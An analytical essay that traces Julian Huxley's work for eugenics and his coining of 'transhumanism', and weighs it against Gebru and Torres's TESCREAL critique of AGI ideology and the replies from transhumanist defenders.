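# Julian Huxley, eugenics and transhumanism in the TESCREAL critique of AI futurism

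## What Huxley wrote about transhumanism and did for eugenics

Julian Huxley (1887–1975) was a British evolutionary biologist, a popular writer on science, and the first Director-General of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. In 1957 he published a short essay that made the word "transhumanism" widely known, and from 1959 to 1962 he was president of the British Eugenics Society. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres cite both facts as part of their argument that the push for artificial general intelligence (AGI) descends from eugenics. AGI means an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can.

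Eugenics is the programme of improving the inherited qualities of a population by influencing who has children. The polymath Francis Galton coined the word in 1883. Positive eugenics encourages births among people judged to have desirable traits, and negative eugenics prevents births among people judged to have undesirable ones. Early British campaigners had minor successes with both, according to the historical survey *Eugenics and the Genetics Society* (Aylward, Fairbanks and colleagues, 2026). Parliament pursued positive eugenics by extending income tax rebates to parents, so that children would cost the middle and professional classes less. The negative measure was the Mental Deficiency Act of 1913, which allowed the authorities to confine people deemed "feeble-minded" in institutions indefinitely but did not authorise sterilisation, which some campaigners had wanted.

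### Offices and campaigns

Huxley became a Fellow of the Eugenics Society in 1925 and joined its Council in 1931. He was vice-president from 1937 to 1944 and president from 1959 to 1962. He had begun to support eugenics publicly before 1925. According to the historian Ingrid Dunér's *Julian Huxley, Evolutionism and the History of Transhumanism* (2025), his hormone experiments on animals put him in the newspapers after the First World War, and he used the attention to argue that the human population should be "carefully and scientifically controlled". In the 1920s he favoured segregating and sterilising people called "feebleminded", a label critics later attacked as too vague to identify any inherited condition. He wanted society or the state to control the individual's right to have children.

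Huxley thought, as was common at the time, that civilisation protected people whom natural selection would once have removed, and so risked lowering the inherited quality of the population. Eugenicists called such an effect "dysgenic". Huxley also recommended that the British government follow the example of Sweden, which had founded a state Institute for Racial Biology in 1922.

In February 1927 Huxley and four other scientists also signed a circular from the Eugenics Society asking members of the Genetical Society, the professional body of British geneticists, for their support. Aylward and colleagues explain that the Eugenics Society was then drafting a bill to legalise sterilisation and needed people who could vouch for the science. Four geneticists joined the following month.

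In 1929 Huxley and his former student C. P. Blacker, a psychiatrist, planned to fund a sterilisation clinic at University College Hospital in London. They expected the clinic to show the operation's benefits and so lead others to adopt it, but legal difficulties stopped the plan. The next year Huxley sat on the Society's new Committee for Legalising Eugenic Sterilisation. Parliament defeated the sterilisation bill in 1931, and Britain never legalised the practice.

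By the 1930s Huxley said he opposed compulsory sterilisation. At a public health congress in 1934 he called the operation humane and said that no responsible person would propose forcing it on anyone. But his standard for consent was low. *The Science of Life*, the popular biology he wrote with H. G. Wells and Wells's son, proposed that people it classed as unteachable could be "bribed or otherwise persuaded" into the operation. According to Dunér, sterilisation was never Huxley's main concern, and he had larger hopes for artificial insemination from selected donors, a form of positive eugenics.

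### Race, class and the lecture of 1936

In 1935, two years after the German government published its compulsory sterilisation scheme, Huxley and the anthropologist A. C. Haddon brought out *We Europeans*, a scientific attack on Nazi race theory. They argued that "race" had no scientific meaning when applied to humans and proposed replacing it with "ethnic group". They also held that population mixing throughout history had done good because it produced biological variety.

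Huxley took the same line before the Eugenics Society itself in 1936, when he gave its annual Galton Lecture, *Eugenics and Society*. He called Nordic supremacy "a myth like any other myth" and said that the word "Aryan" could have no genetic meaning because it denoted the speakers of a type of language. He was less decided about German eugenic practice. He allowed that many people would uphold the value of the new German measures, "even if some of them be crude and unscientific", but replied that the result would be dysgenic if it led in the long run to overpopulation and war.

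Huxley still thought that human groups might differ in inherited ability. He had published racist views in *The Spectator* in 1924, after a period in the United States. In the 1936 lecture, a year after proposing to scrap the concept of race, he said that ethnic groups might differ genetically in intelligence and temperament. Dunér reports both positions without trying to resolve the contradiction, which seems right. *We Europeans* is good evidence that Huxley opposed Nazi racial doctrine, but not that he had stopped thinking in racial terms.

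Most of what is original in the lecture concerns class. Eugenicists of the older school had found the poor on average shorter, weaker and lower in measured intelligence than the rich, and concluded that their heredity was worse. Huxley answered that nobody could be sure which of these differences were inherited while the two groups lived in different conditions. Bernhardt-Radu (2025), in *Helping to Bridge the Gap Between Genetics and Development*, traces this argument to Huxley's training at Oxford before the First World War, where his teachers treated every visible trait as the joint product of heredity and surroundings. On that view, a poor child's height is weak evidence about the child's genes unless the child has eaten as well as a rich one.

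Huxley therefore wanted to equalize conditions first, through better diet, facilities for exercise and equal chances of education. The differences that remained would be genetic, and eugenics could then act on them. In the lecture, he said society had to identify the "genetically inferior stocks" with more certainty and arrange for "faster reproduction of superior stocks", and he thought neither was possible without a change of social system. The lecture shows that he criticized class prejudice in eugenics, but also that he wanted equality partly because it would make selection accurate.

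Like Huxley, many others supported some form of eugenics at one time or another, including the geneticists J. B. S. Haldane and H. J. Muller and the Fabian socialists Beatrice and Sidney Webb. But probably few spoke of it with more fervour than Huxley. He said at the start of the lecture that once people had grasped evolutionary biology, eugenics would "inevitably become part of the religion of the future".

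### From UNESCO to a new word

Ten years later, after the Nazi camps had been exposed, Huxley included eugenics in the philosophy he proposed for UNESCO, a new United Nations agency. In *UNESCO Its Purpose and Its Philosophy* (Huxley, 1946), he wrote that natural selection had improved man's innate mental powers in the distant past and that "deliberate eugenic measures" could improve them further. He distinguished two kinds of biological inequality, variety and difference in level. He valued variety in build, temperament and talent, and condemned attempts to make any race or nation "pure", or to exterminate any racial group, as scientifically wrong and opposed to human progress. But people also differed in level, and he considered the existence of "weaklings, fools, and moral deficients" simply bad. He therefore wanted eugenics to preserve the variety and raise the average.

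Huxley acknowledged in 1946 that any radical eugenic policy would be politically and psychologically impossible for many years. He asked UNESCO to have the problem studied and the public informed, so that much that was then unthinkable "may at least become thinkable". In a later passage he admitted that eugenics had always been in danger of becoming a pseudo-science built on assumptions of racial or class superiority, and he proposed bringing it wholly within science to prevent this. UNESCO declined to adopt the pamphlet as an official document.

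The pamphlet called its outlook "evolutionary humanism". Huxley had earlier used "scientific humanism", and neither name satisfied him. On 11 February 1951 he asked in a private note, which Dunér found among his papers, "Why not Transhumanism for the religion of the future?" He reasoned that the prefix implied transformation and pointed to the future, while "evolutionary" pointed back to the biological past. In 1936 he had said that eugenics would become part of "the religion of the future", and his return to the phrase shows that he was still working on the same project. It does not make "transhumanism" a new name for eugenics, because even in 1936 eugenics was to be only a part of that religion.

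Huxley first used the word "transhumanism" in public on 19 and 20 April 1951, in a two-part lecture in Washington titled "Knowledge, Morality and Destiny", which the journal *Psychiatry* printed that year. He based transhumanism on the idea that humanity was trying "to overcome its limitations" and develop more fully. The word reached a wide public only in 1957, when he made it the title of the opening essay in his collection *New Bottles for New Wine*. Many accounts wrongly date the coinage to that year, and others to his 1927 book *Religion Without Revelation*. Dunér attributes the 1927 error to a revised edition of that book, which also came out in 1957.

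Others had used the word before Huxley. The French engineer Jean Coutrot used *transhumanisme* in 1937 to mean a union of rival humanisms, an idea that did not involve evolution. The Canadian author W. D. Lighthall used the term in 1940, and the French Jesuit Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, later a friend of Huxley's, had been writing "trans-humaine" since the late 1930s. In his own note, Huxley mentions none of them and names a character in T. S. Eliot's play *The Cocktail Party* as the word's source.

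### The essay of 1957

*Transhumanism* (1957, reprinted in 2015) is five pages long and reads more like a sermon than a programme. It begins by claiming that the universe is becoming conscious of itself through human minds. In Huxley's best-known image, it is as if man had been appointed "managing director of the biggest business of all, the business of evolution". Huxley says man was not asked whether he wanted the job and cannot refuse it, because human actions already decide the future direction of evolution on earth, whether people know it or not, and they can choose only whether to do the job consciously.

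Readers have some reason to see eugenics in this, because Huxley had told the Eugenics Society in his 1936 lecture that managing evolution on this planet was humanity's role. But in the essay he says the job "really boils down to" the fullest realisation of human possibilities, by the individual, the community and the species. Nearly all his examples are of people making more of the capacities they have. He writes that a child's growth after birth is neither automatic nor predetermined, but depends on circumstances and effort, and that ordinary boys and girls can find real meaning in painting, mathematics or science if someone teaches them in the right way. He asks why people who can learn the techniques of dancing or tennis could not also learn those of mystical ecstasy or spiritual peace. Most human beings, he says, develop only a small fraction of their mental and spiritual powers, and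 the first task is to explore human nature and find out what people can do.

He proposes means of the same sort: a "more favourable social environment" with beautiful towns, education and self-education, and training in the inner life. He describes a double duty to fulfil oneself and to serve others, which includes promoting the welfare of future generations and the advancement of the species. The essay does not contain the words "eugenics", "gene", "heredity" or "machine". It does not mention merging with technology or leaving the body behind, and its definition of the new belief seems to rule such things out: "man remaining man, but transcending himself", by realising new possibilities "of and for his human nature".

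Two passages fit this gentle reading less well. One is the statement that "quality of people, not mere quantity, is what we must aim at". Huxley concludes from it only that the world needs a concerted policy to check population growth. Population growth is a central worry of the book, which has a long chapter on it and a preface warning that man may become a cancer of the planet. But "quality" was an old term among eugenicists, and Huxley had drawn the same contrast in the UNESCO pamphlet, under the heading "Quality and Quantity". He wanted to raise the highest level that man could attain, and he applied this to opportunities, to training and "to the human material itself". A reader of the pamphlet could fairly take the 1957 sentence to cover heredity too, although nothing in the essay requires that reading.

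The other is the ending, where Huxley writes that once enough people believe in transhumanism, the species will be on the threshold of an existence as different from ours as ours is from that of Pekin man, the early human whose fossils came from a cave near Beijing. A difference that large is strange if man is to remain man, because a modern reader differs from Pekin man considerably in biology as well as in education. In a single sentence of the 1946 pamphlet, Huxley had said that natural selection improved the human mind from Pekin man onward and that eugenics could improve it further. He may have meant only a difference in culture and awareness when he returned to the comparison, but he doesn't specify in the essay.

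### Eugenics in the rest of the book, and after

The index to Huxley's *New Bottles for New Wine* lists eugenics twice, both times in essays other than the opening one on transhumanism and the reprinted Washington lecture. In the first passage, from an essay on progress, Huxley says that humans now change mainly through culture, but that man could also change genetically "if he were deliberately to practise eugenics". He describes this as artificial selection, like that used by breeders of animals and plants, and says it could work faster and less wastefully than natural selection. Two pages earlier, in a remark not listed in the index, he warns that progress could fail if dysgenic reproduction lowered the average of innate intellectual and moral qualities too far.

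The second passage is more important because it comes in the closing essay, "Evolutionary Humanism", which began as a lecture in 1953. "Evolutionary humanism has eugenic implications also," Huxley writes, though he considers them largely theoretical for the moment. He expects that within a century scientists will know what can be done negatively, to lighten the burden of inherited deficiency, and positively, to raise the whole level of innate human capacity. He predicts that people will then see creating a eugenic policy as an urgent and inspiring task, and obstructing it on political or theological grounds as immoral.

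Whether this counts as a statement about transhumanism depends on how far the two names mean the same thing. Huxley treated them as nearly interchangeable. He moved between them in the book, as a reviewer in *The Times Literary Supplement* noted, and cross-referenced them in its index. The index entry for transhumanism covers much of the closing essay, though not the page on eugenics. On this evidence, Huxley's transhumanism, the belief that humanity can and should consciously direct its own further evolution and realise its unused possibilities, allowed for eugenics from the start, as a method for later use. But eugenics takes up only a paragraph here and a sentence there in a book of some three hundred pages. The Spectator's review of the collection, *Latter-Day Saints* (1958), described it as a rational creed drawn from evolution, and found it inadequate for readers who wanted to know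 how to be kind and do right.

Two years after the essay appeared, Huxley became president of the Eugenics Society, aged about seventy-two. On 6 June 1962, in the year his presidency ended, he gave the Galton Lecture for the second time, in London. The Society's journal, *The Eugenics Review*, printed it across twenty pages that October. Its title, *Eugenics in evolutionary perspective* (Huxley, 1962), joined the two subjects he had been bringing together since the 1920s.

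## Gebru and Torres's argument from eugenics to AGI

Gebru and Torres made their case in *The TESCREAL bundle*, a paper published in the online journal *First Monday* in April 2024. In the abstract, they argue that the values behind much of the push for AGI come from "the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century". They say that, as a result, the eugenicists' racism, ableism and other prejudices remain widespread among people trying to build AGI, and they urge researchers to work on defined tasks instead. Torres had published much of the historical argument the year before in a series of essays for the online magazine Truthdig.

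Gebru studies bias in algorithms. She co-founded the group Black in AI, and in 2021 she founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). She says she lost her previous job, at Google, for raising concerns about language models. Torres writes about the history and ethics of human extinction, and once belonged to the movement the paper criticises. In *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*, Torres told Sirius about being very critical of transhumanism at first, in the mid-2000s. Torres later spent years among longtermists and identified as one until about 2019.

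Torres has given three reasons for leaving: reading scholars who were not white men, finding the philosophical arguments for longtermism weaker than expected, and learning how often utopian movements had turned violent.

### The seven letters

The acronym began as a way to save words. Gebru had proposed a paper on eugenic thinking in the AGI movement, but she and Torres kept having to stop and explain which groups each person belonged to. They went through the letters at Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a live event in July 2023:

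- Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to enhance the human organism radically.
- Extropianism was the first organised transhumanist movement, which grew up around Max More's Extropy Institute in the early 1990s.
- Singularitarianism emphasises the "singularity", usually meaning the point at which an AI system starts improving itself and soon far surpasses human intelligence.
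- Cosmism, in the modern form set out by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, adds the colonisation of space and the re-engineering of the universe.
- Rationalism is the outlook of a community, associated with the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, that tries to make its members think more rationally.
- Effective altruism is the attempt to work out, from evidence, how to do the most good possible.
- Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

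Torres called transhumanism the "backbone" of the bundle and longtermism the "galaxy brain" on top, because longtermism combines the themes of the others into one view of what the future ought to be. That view relies partly on estimates of how many people could exist. On one estimate that Torres cites, 10^58 people could live in the accessible universe, while about 1.3 billion people live in poverty now. That is more than 10^48 future people for each poor person today, so anyone who accepts the estimate and wants to help as many people as possible will think almost entirely about the future.

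Few longtermists say this so bluntly. In *Longtermism and Eugenics*, a 2023 primer in Truthdig, Torres distinguishes a moderate version of longtermism, which treats the far future as one key moral priority, from a radical version, which holds that nothing matters more. The philosopher William MacAskill defends the moderate version in *What We Owe the Future*, but Torres notes that MacAskill also told a reporter that the radical version was "probably right".

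### From Galton to AGI

Gebru and Torres call the movement that Galton began first-wave eugenics. According to Jaiswal's (2025) summary of their paper, they date its decline to the 1970s. First-wave eugenicists tried to change populations by influencing who had children, which takes many generations.

According to Torres, some of these eugenicists reasoned that if selective breeding could produce the best possible human beings, there was no reason not to go further and create a superior species. Torres places this idea in the early twentieth century and considers it the origin of transhumanism. On this account, transhumanists adopted the aim of eugenics and made it more ambitious.

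Second-wave eugenics, which Gebru and Torres date from the 1990s, differs from the first wave in its method. Genetic engineering arrived in the 1970s, and by the 1980s people were discussing nanotechnology that might modify the body. Such techniques could in theory improve people within a single generation, without anyone managing the reproduction of a whole population. Defenders of the second wave speak of "liberal eugenics", in which parents or individuals choose genetic improvements without the state imposing them. Torres counts modern transhumanism as the most notable example, and doubts that such a programme would stay liberal in practice.

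Modern transhumanism emerged in the late 1980s and early 1990s and combined the older ambition with the newer methods. Extropians, singularitarians and cosmists developed versions of it, and the rationalist, effective altruist and longtermist movements formed in overlapping communities.

Torres says adherents of the TESCREAL bundle want a future in which people live forever, spread through space and exist in enormous numbers as digital minds. AGI is the means to this future, because a superintelligent machine could deliver all of it, but a badly designed one could destroy any chance of it. Gebru and Torres therefore treat the hopes and fears about AGI as "two sides of the same coin". Accelerationists want to build AGI quickly and "doomers" expect it to kill everyone, but Torres says they share the same utopia and disagree mainly about how likely AGI is to bring it about.

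Goertzel is their clearest case. Gebru had expected to find only a subtle, indirect link between eugenics and AGI. She then read Goertzel's cosmist writings and the first book on AGI, which he and a collaborator published in 2007, and concluded that he wanted AGI in order to create posthuman beings. Since Torres credits Goertzel with naming AGI, this is good evidence that transhumanist hopes were present when the field got its name. It does not show that those hopes came from eugenics, so the critics need someone like Huxley to make that connection.

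### What the critics say about Huxley

Torres mentions Huxley in one sentence of the primer, writing that he "presided over the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962" while promoting the transhumanist idea that humanity can "transcend itself" by controlling "the mechanisms of heredity" and using "a method of genetic change", which Torres identifies in brackets as eugenics. According to Globaia's guide to the *First Monday* paper, the paper also gives the dates of Huxley's presidency and quotes his 1957 essay.

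The dates are right, but the quotation is misleading. The words about the species transcending itself come from the 1957 essay, which never mentions heredity, so Torres must have taken the phrase about the mechanisms of heredity from elsewhere in Huxley's work. Huxley held both views and published them in the same book, but quoting them in a single sentence will make readers think he defined transhumanism as genetic improvement, which he did not do in the essay.

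Torres sometimes leaves Huxley out of the history. Truthdig's *A Short History of Eugenics*, another of the 2023 essays, runs from Plato through Galton and the forced sterilisations of the twentieth century to liberal eugenics and the philosopher Nick Bostrom without mentioning him. Neither Gebru nor Torres named Huxley at the live event, where Torres said only that "20th-century eugenicists" had developed transhumanism.

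Huxley's role in the argument is fairly narrow. Without him, Gebru and Torres could still call modern transhumanism a form of liberal eugenics, because that claim depends on what transhumanists propose to do. But they would find it harder to show that transhumanism descends from the older eugenics movement, since Huxley is the person who most visibly belonged to both.

### Descent, resemblance and community

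In Jaiswal's summary, Gebru and Torres list four properties that the seven outlooks share: common roots and overlapping communities, a belief in both utopia and apocalypse, discriminatory attitudes, and great influence. The list mixes claims that need different evidence. One is that the ideas descend from eugenics, another is that they resemble it because the people who hold them still rank human traits and lives, and a third is that the seven outlooks belong to one community with the same members and funders.

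If the claim of descent is true, it gives a reason to look for old assumptions in the newer ideas, but it doesn't show that anyone still holds them. The claim also fits some of the ideologies better than others. In the primer, Torres traces the altruism in effective altruism not to Huxley but to a 1972 article by the philosopher Peter Singer about the duty to help people in poverty. Gebru remarked at the live event that the "REAL" part of the acronym does not have to be transhumanist, although longtermists seemed to her very much like transhumanists. She saw in all seven a wish to maximise some kind of value. The case for longtermism's descent from transhumanism is stronger, because Bostrom, one of longtermism's founders, defined "existential risk" in transhumanist terms in his first paper on the subject. The term, which covers threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential, has since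 become the movement's central concept.

The argument from resemblance does not depend on Huxley, because it concerns what people believe now. Most of the detailed evidence for it is in Torres's January 2023 Truthdig essay, *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics*. The essay opens with an email that Bostrom sent to the Extropians' mailing list in 1996, when he was a 23-year-old graduate student. He wrote that Black people were less intelligent than white people, said that he liked the sentence and thought it true, and used a racial slur. When he heard that someone was searching the archive, he published an apology in which he called the slur repulsive but left it to others to debate whether genes play any role in differences between groups. Torres finds it hard to avoid the conclusion that Bostrom still believes what he wrote in 1996, but this is an inference, because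 Bostrom declined to take a position in the apology.

Bostrom's academic work is better evidence. In 2002 he listed "dysgenic pressures" among the existential risks, because in some places people of higher intellectual achievement seemed to have fewer children. Huxley's generation had the same fear and also used the word "dysgenic". Bostrom and his colleague Anders Sandberg repeated the point about IQ and fertility in 2017, citing three papers from the 1970s and 1980s, one of which compared the test scores and family sizes of white and nonwhite people.

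Torres also cites Yudkowsky, who was asked in 2012 how he would design a eugenics programme and replied with a ten-part plan. It began with textbooks on animal breeding and included taxes or benefits for parents according to a child's expected value to society. The question was hypothetical, but the plan shares both the method and the aim of first-wave eugenics. Another of Torres's examples is the blogger Scott Alexander, whom many effective altruists admire and who wrote that "dysgenics is real", though slow and probably not catastrophic. Torres also notes that Sandberg and the philosopher Julian Savulescu took figures linking IQ to poverty and crime from *The Bell Curve* (1994), in which Richard Herrnstein and Charles Murray made claims about race and intelligence that Torres calls scientific racism.

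Other evidence is weaker. Several leading longtermists appeared on the writer Sam Harris's podcast after he had defended Murray on it, and MacAskill's book carried an endorsement from Harris. This is evidence of whom they were willing to associate with. Torres's primer describes such cases more cautiously, as a "degree of comfort with, and tolerance of" these attitudes.

Transhumanists have long denied the charge. Torres quotes Bostrom's statement that racism and sexism are unacceptable, and the World Transhumanist Association's rejection of the "racialist and classist assumptions" of the old eugenics programmes, but replies that the record suggests the opposite. Bostrom's remarks on dysgenic pressures and Yudkowsky's on breeding do seem to resemble eugenic thinking. It is much less clear how far the resemblance extends to everyone the acronym covers, because Torres collected striking cases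 rather than surveying the whole group.

These examples also do not fully support the claim Gebru and Torres make in the abstract of the *First Monday* paper, that the attitudes persist "as a result" of the eugenic roots. Several of the examples lead back to Murray or to research on IQ and fertility, and none leads to Huxley. Torres points out that eugenicists helped to develop IQ tests, so the attitudes may still descend from eugenics. On this evidence, though, they do so through the psychology of intelligence at least as much as through transhumanism.

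The claim about community is the easiest to document. Bostrom alone links most of the movements in the acronym. He is a transhumanist who took part in the Extropian movement, expected a singularity, helped to found longtermism, and ran an institute that shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism. Gebru traces the funding of the AI companies. Elon Musk and Peter Thiel funded DeepMind, and Musk and others founded OpenAI after Google had bought DeepMind. Some of OpenAI's staff then left to found Anthropic, which took hundreds of millions of dollars from the effective altruist Sam Bankman-Fried and other donors in the same circle. Jaiswal reports the paper's estimate that current and former billionaires have put tens of billions of dollars into the TESCREAL movements.

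If this is right, it explains how a few small movements gained so much influence over AI and is a fair reason to study them together. But we cannot infer from it what any particular donor or engineer believes. Gebru and Torres accept this, writing that the ideologies drive the race to AGI even though not everyone who works on AGI subscribes to them.

### Why they want well-defined systems

Gebru and Torres want researchers to build "well-defined, well-scoped systems" rather than AGI, because they think nobody can properly test AGI for safety. Engineers can evaluate a system with a specific application by checking how well and how safely it performs that application, but a system meant to do anything has no settled list of uses to check. AGI's developers also have not agreed on a definition. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* quotes several, including OpenAI's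 "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

In their abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society has reprinted, Gebru and Torres ask why so many people in the field treat AGI as an unquestioned goal if nobody can test it. They answer that the goal comes from an ideology, a "quest to create a superior being akin to a machine-god". The history of eugenics is meant to explain why people make what Gebru and Torres consider an engineering mistake, and their case that it is a mistake is a separate argument. A reader could accept the argument about testing and reject everything they say about Huxley, or accept the history and think that developers can test general systems well enough.

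The critics link the history of eugenics more closely to current AI practice when they discuss present harm. If the future holds 10^58 people, almost anything that happens to people today looks small, and Torres quotes Bostrom's description of the worst disasters of the past as "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". Gebru sees the same attitude in AI companies. She cites Kenyan workers who filtered disturbing text for ChatGPT, one of whom said he had lost his family because of five months of the work. The paper adds the environmental damage from large models, which harms marginalised groups most, and datasets so big that their makers are less likely to document or understand them. Companies can still call themselves "AI safety" organisations because they talk about a future catastrophe. Gebru compares them to the eugenicists, who she says also "wanted to do the most good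 possible".

### Later uses of the argument

Others have repeated the point about testing without much of the history. The position paper *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) cites Gebru and Torres in opposing AGI as the field's goal. In a podcast episode recorded in December 2025, Bender, a linguist, and Hanna, DAIR's director of research, discussed a new definition of AGI from Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and his co-authors. They objected that AGI is "unscoped technology, and therefore an invalid engineering goal", and credited this criticism to Gebru and the AI researcher Margaret Mitchell, among others.

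Anita Say Chan's book *Predatory Data* (2025) also draws a link with eugenics, connecting how eugenicists collected data and made predictions about people with the practices of today's technology companies. Torres's later reference chapter, *TESCREAL*, dates the movement from the early 1990s and gives it two older roots, twentieth-century eugenics and nineteenth-century Russian cosmism, which has no connection to Huxley.

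Torres (2025), in *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, made the same charge against Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who warned in their new book that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. In its summary of the essay, Truthdig accused the two of hiding a "radical transhumanist agenda" behind concern about safety. Yudkowsky and Soares are a harder case for the critics than Goertzel because they, too, want companies to stop building such systems. Torres therefore disagrees with them about the future they hope for afterwards.

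*Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper on anti-Blackness in AI safety, builds on the *First Monday* argument with the work of the Jamaican theorist Sylvia Wynter. Wynter held that Western thought takes one kind of person, whom it calls "Man", for humanity as a whole. The utopias of the TESCREAL bundle promise to liberate all of humanity but, according to the paper, likewise leave out Black and other marginalised people. This claim is about resemblance, and readers can test it against what AI safety organisations publish now, whatever they decide about Huxley.

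## How transhumanists and other defenders reply

Transhumanists were answering the charge of eugenics well before Gebru and Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL. Some of the statements defenders still rely on are about twenty years old, and only the newer ones address the seven movements together.

### Whether Huxley is an ancestor

Max More discusses Huxley in three sentences of *The Philosophy of Transhumanism* (2013). He says that Huxley's 1957 use of the word comes closer to the modern sense than Dante's or T. S. Eliot's, but that Huxley never developed his evolutionary view into a philosophical position. He adds that the modern movement coined the term independently and learned of Huxley's use only years later. More makes the same claim in Metanexus' *H+: True Transhumanism*, where he credits himself with the modern sense and dates it to his 1990 essay.

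More looks much further back for ancestors, to Pico della Mirandola, who in 1486 imagined God telling Adam to choose his own form, and the Marquis de Condorcet, who wondered in 1795 whether people might one day die only from accidents or slow decay. Bostrom (2005), in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, similarly finds the roots of transhumanism in "rational humanism", the tradition of Bacon, Kant and Condorcet that relied on science and critical reason instead of revelation.

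Bostrom credits Huxley with what appears to be the first use of the word "transhumanism", quotes the 1957 essay, and then moves on to robots and artificial intelligence. He introduces Huxley as a distinguished biologist, the first head of UNESCO and a founder of the World Wildlife Fund. A few paragraphs earlier he describes how American states forcibly sterilised some 64,000 people, but he never mentions that Huxley was a eugenicist. This is a serious omission in a history of transhumanist thought, because readers will assume that the eugenics and the word came from different people.

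The artist and designer Natasha Vita-More, a former president of the Extropy Institute, rejects the link altogether. *Intellectual Coherence in a Complex World* (Vita-More, 2026) lists "Transhumanism Grew Out of Eugenics" among a series of claims she considers mistaken. She doesn't name Huxley, but she allows that people sometimes trace the connection to mid-century discussions of human evolution, when "the language of eugenics was still in circulation". This wording is too mild for Huxley, who was still promoting eugenics itself in the 1950s. She considers the transhumanist philosophy of the 1990s a separate development, built on pluralism and individual rights.

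Torres answers that the argument about descent concerns the idea, no matter who named it. In Tribune's *The Curious Sci-Fi Beliefs of the AI Tech Elite* (2025), Torres calls the transhumanism of the early twentieth century "eugenics on steroids" because it aimed to create a superior species. Max More could have coined the word independently and still have inherited that aim from someone else.

The transhumanists' own histories suggest that this might have been J. B. S. Haldane, who supported eugenics as Huxley did. More lists him among thinkers who may have influenced the movement indirectly. Humanity+, the main transhumanist organisation, calls Haldane's 1923 essay *Daedalus* "a significant stimulus" in its FAQ, *What is Transhumanism?* Bostrom notes that Haldane expected people to use genetics to become taller, healthier and smarter. The FAQ also says that the Second World War redirected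 some of the "currents that result in today's transhumanism", and the first one it discusses is the eugenics movement. Transhumanism's history would therefore still include eugenics if Huxley were left out.

### Coercion and choice

Defenders also argue that eugenics was wrong because states forced it on people, and that modern transhumanists oppose such coercion. The FAQ defines eugenics "in the narrow sense" as the pre-war movement to sterilise the "genetically unfit" against their will and encourage the genetically advantaged to breed. It condemns the coercion and the prejudice, and adds that selective breeding could not have achieved much in any useful time. It says transhumanists uphold bodily autonomy and "procreative liberty", under which parents decide whether to have children, how, and with what technology. Bostrom's *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005) likewise argues that individuals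 should have broad discretion over their own enhancements, and that parents should normally have the right to choose enhancements for their children.

Supporters of such liberal eugenics say that parents may already shape a child through diet and schooling, and that they should be equally free to use genetics, provided the state does not dictate what a good child is. Bostrom's history cites Julian Savulescu's example of a couple having IVF who must choose between two embryos, identical except that one has a gene predisposing it to asthma. Savulescu thinks they ought to choose the other embryo, because that child can expect a better life. By "ought" he means that others may try to persuade the couple but may not force them.

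The FAQ would still let the state forbid modifications that clearly harm a child, and subsidise genetic counselling, abortion and gene therapy so that free choices result in fewer disabilities in the next generation. It acknowledges that some disability activists would call such policies eugenic, but replies that society may have a legitimate interest in whether children are born healthy. This is a public aim for the whole population, though parents remain free to ignore it.

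Critics reply that people can rank lives without compelling anyone. Lakshmanan, in *The New Eugenics of Transhumanism*, observes that Bostrom, Savulescu and the philosopher John Harris leave the decision to individuals but insist that people are obliged to pursue the posthuman. Even if no one enforces such a duty, it implies that it would be better for parents to have some children than others. The philosopher Miriam Solomon (2009) raised a milder form of the objection on a question-and-answer site. She agreed with a reader that enhancing willing people safely and fairly need not be immoral, but she would not call it "improvement" because that word raises the old question of classing human beings as better or worse.

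Free choices can also have the same combined effect as compulsion. Suppose 1,000 children a year would be born with an inherited form of deafness, but nine in ten of the couples choose a different embryo. A hundred deaf children are then born, the same number as if the state had compelled those 900 couples. The Center for Genetics and Society's *What Is Transhumanism and Why Do People Associate It With Eugenics?* makes this kind of complaint when it says that methods some prominent transhumanists endorse "aim for the same end" as eugenics.

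Defenders can fairly answer that forced sterilisation was wrong mainly because of what it did to the person sterilised, not because of the total, and that nobody in the example has suffered anything like it. I think this answers the gravest charge but not the smaller one. The hundred deaf children will probably find fewer schools and fewer people who sign, and their parents may have to explain why they let their children be born deaf. The next couple will then feel more pressure to screen, although no law has changed.

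Consent also does not cover everyone affected. Vita-More rests her case on informed consent and voluntary choice, while the FAQ defends the right of individuals to redesign "themselves and their own descendants". Descendants cannot consent in advance, but they cannot consent to the genes they get by chance either. Their lack of consent is therefore a reason for caution about what parents choose, but not obviously a reason to stop parents from choosing.

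The FAQ is unclear about which traits count as better. It supports some uniformity if that means making everyone "healthy, strong, intelligent, and attractive". But it also lists attractiveness among the "positional" traits, which benefit one person only at the expense of others, and says that people should emphasize these less.

This reply leaves out Huxley, and he does not fit it well. His views of the 1920s were plainly wrong by its standard, but by 1934 he too publicly opposed compulsory sterilisation. If compulsion is what made eugenics wrong, much of what Huxley later wanted was not wrong, and transhumanists would have less reason to distance themselves from him.

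### Whether ancestry matters

Another reply accepts that transhumanism has eugenicist ancestors and denies that this counts against it. To judge an idea true or false by where it came from, and not by the reasons for it, is to commit the genetic fallacy. ("Genetic" here refers to origins and has nothing to do with genes.)

Statistics provides a good example. Galton, who founded eugenics, also worked out the idea of correlation, a measure of how closely two quantities vary together, while he was studying heredity. It would be absurd for doctors to ignore the correlation between smoking and lung cancer because of that history. The formula gives the same answer whoever devised it, and anyone who wants to dispute the finding has to look for a fault in the data or the reasoning. Similarly, Marie Stopes and Margaret Sanger promoted birth control partly on eugenic grounds, but a woman who uses it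 because she doesn't want a child does so for a reason unrelated to eugenics.

Eugenics also had such broad support that transhumanism is far from alone in descending from it. Gray (2022), in *The sinister return of eugenics*, describes the first international eugenics congress, which brought 800 delegates to a London hotel in July 1912. Liberals and socialists attended as well as right-wing racists. If eugenicist origins discredited an idea, they would discredit much of twentieth-century social reform along with transhumanism. Gray, however, warns that the belief that humans can be "engineered" has returned in the era of Big Tech, and the example of 1912 suggests that progressive intentions offer little protection against it.

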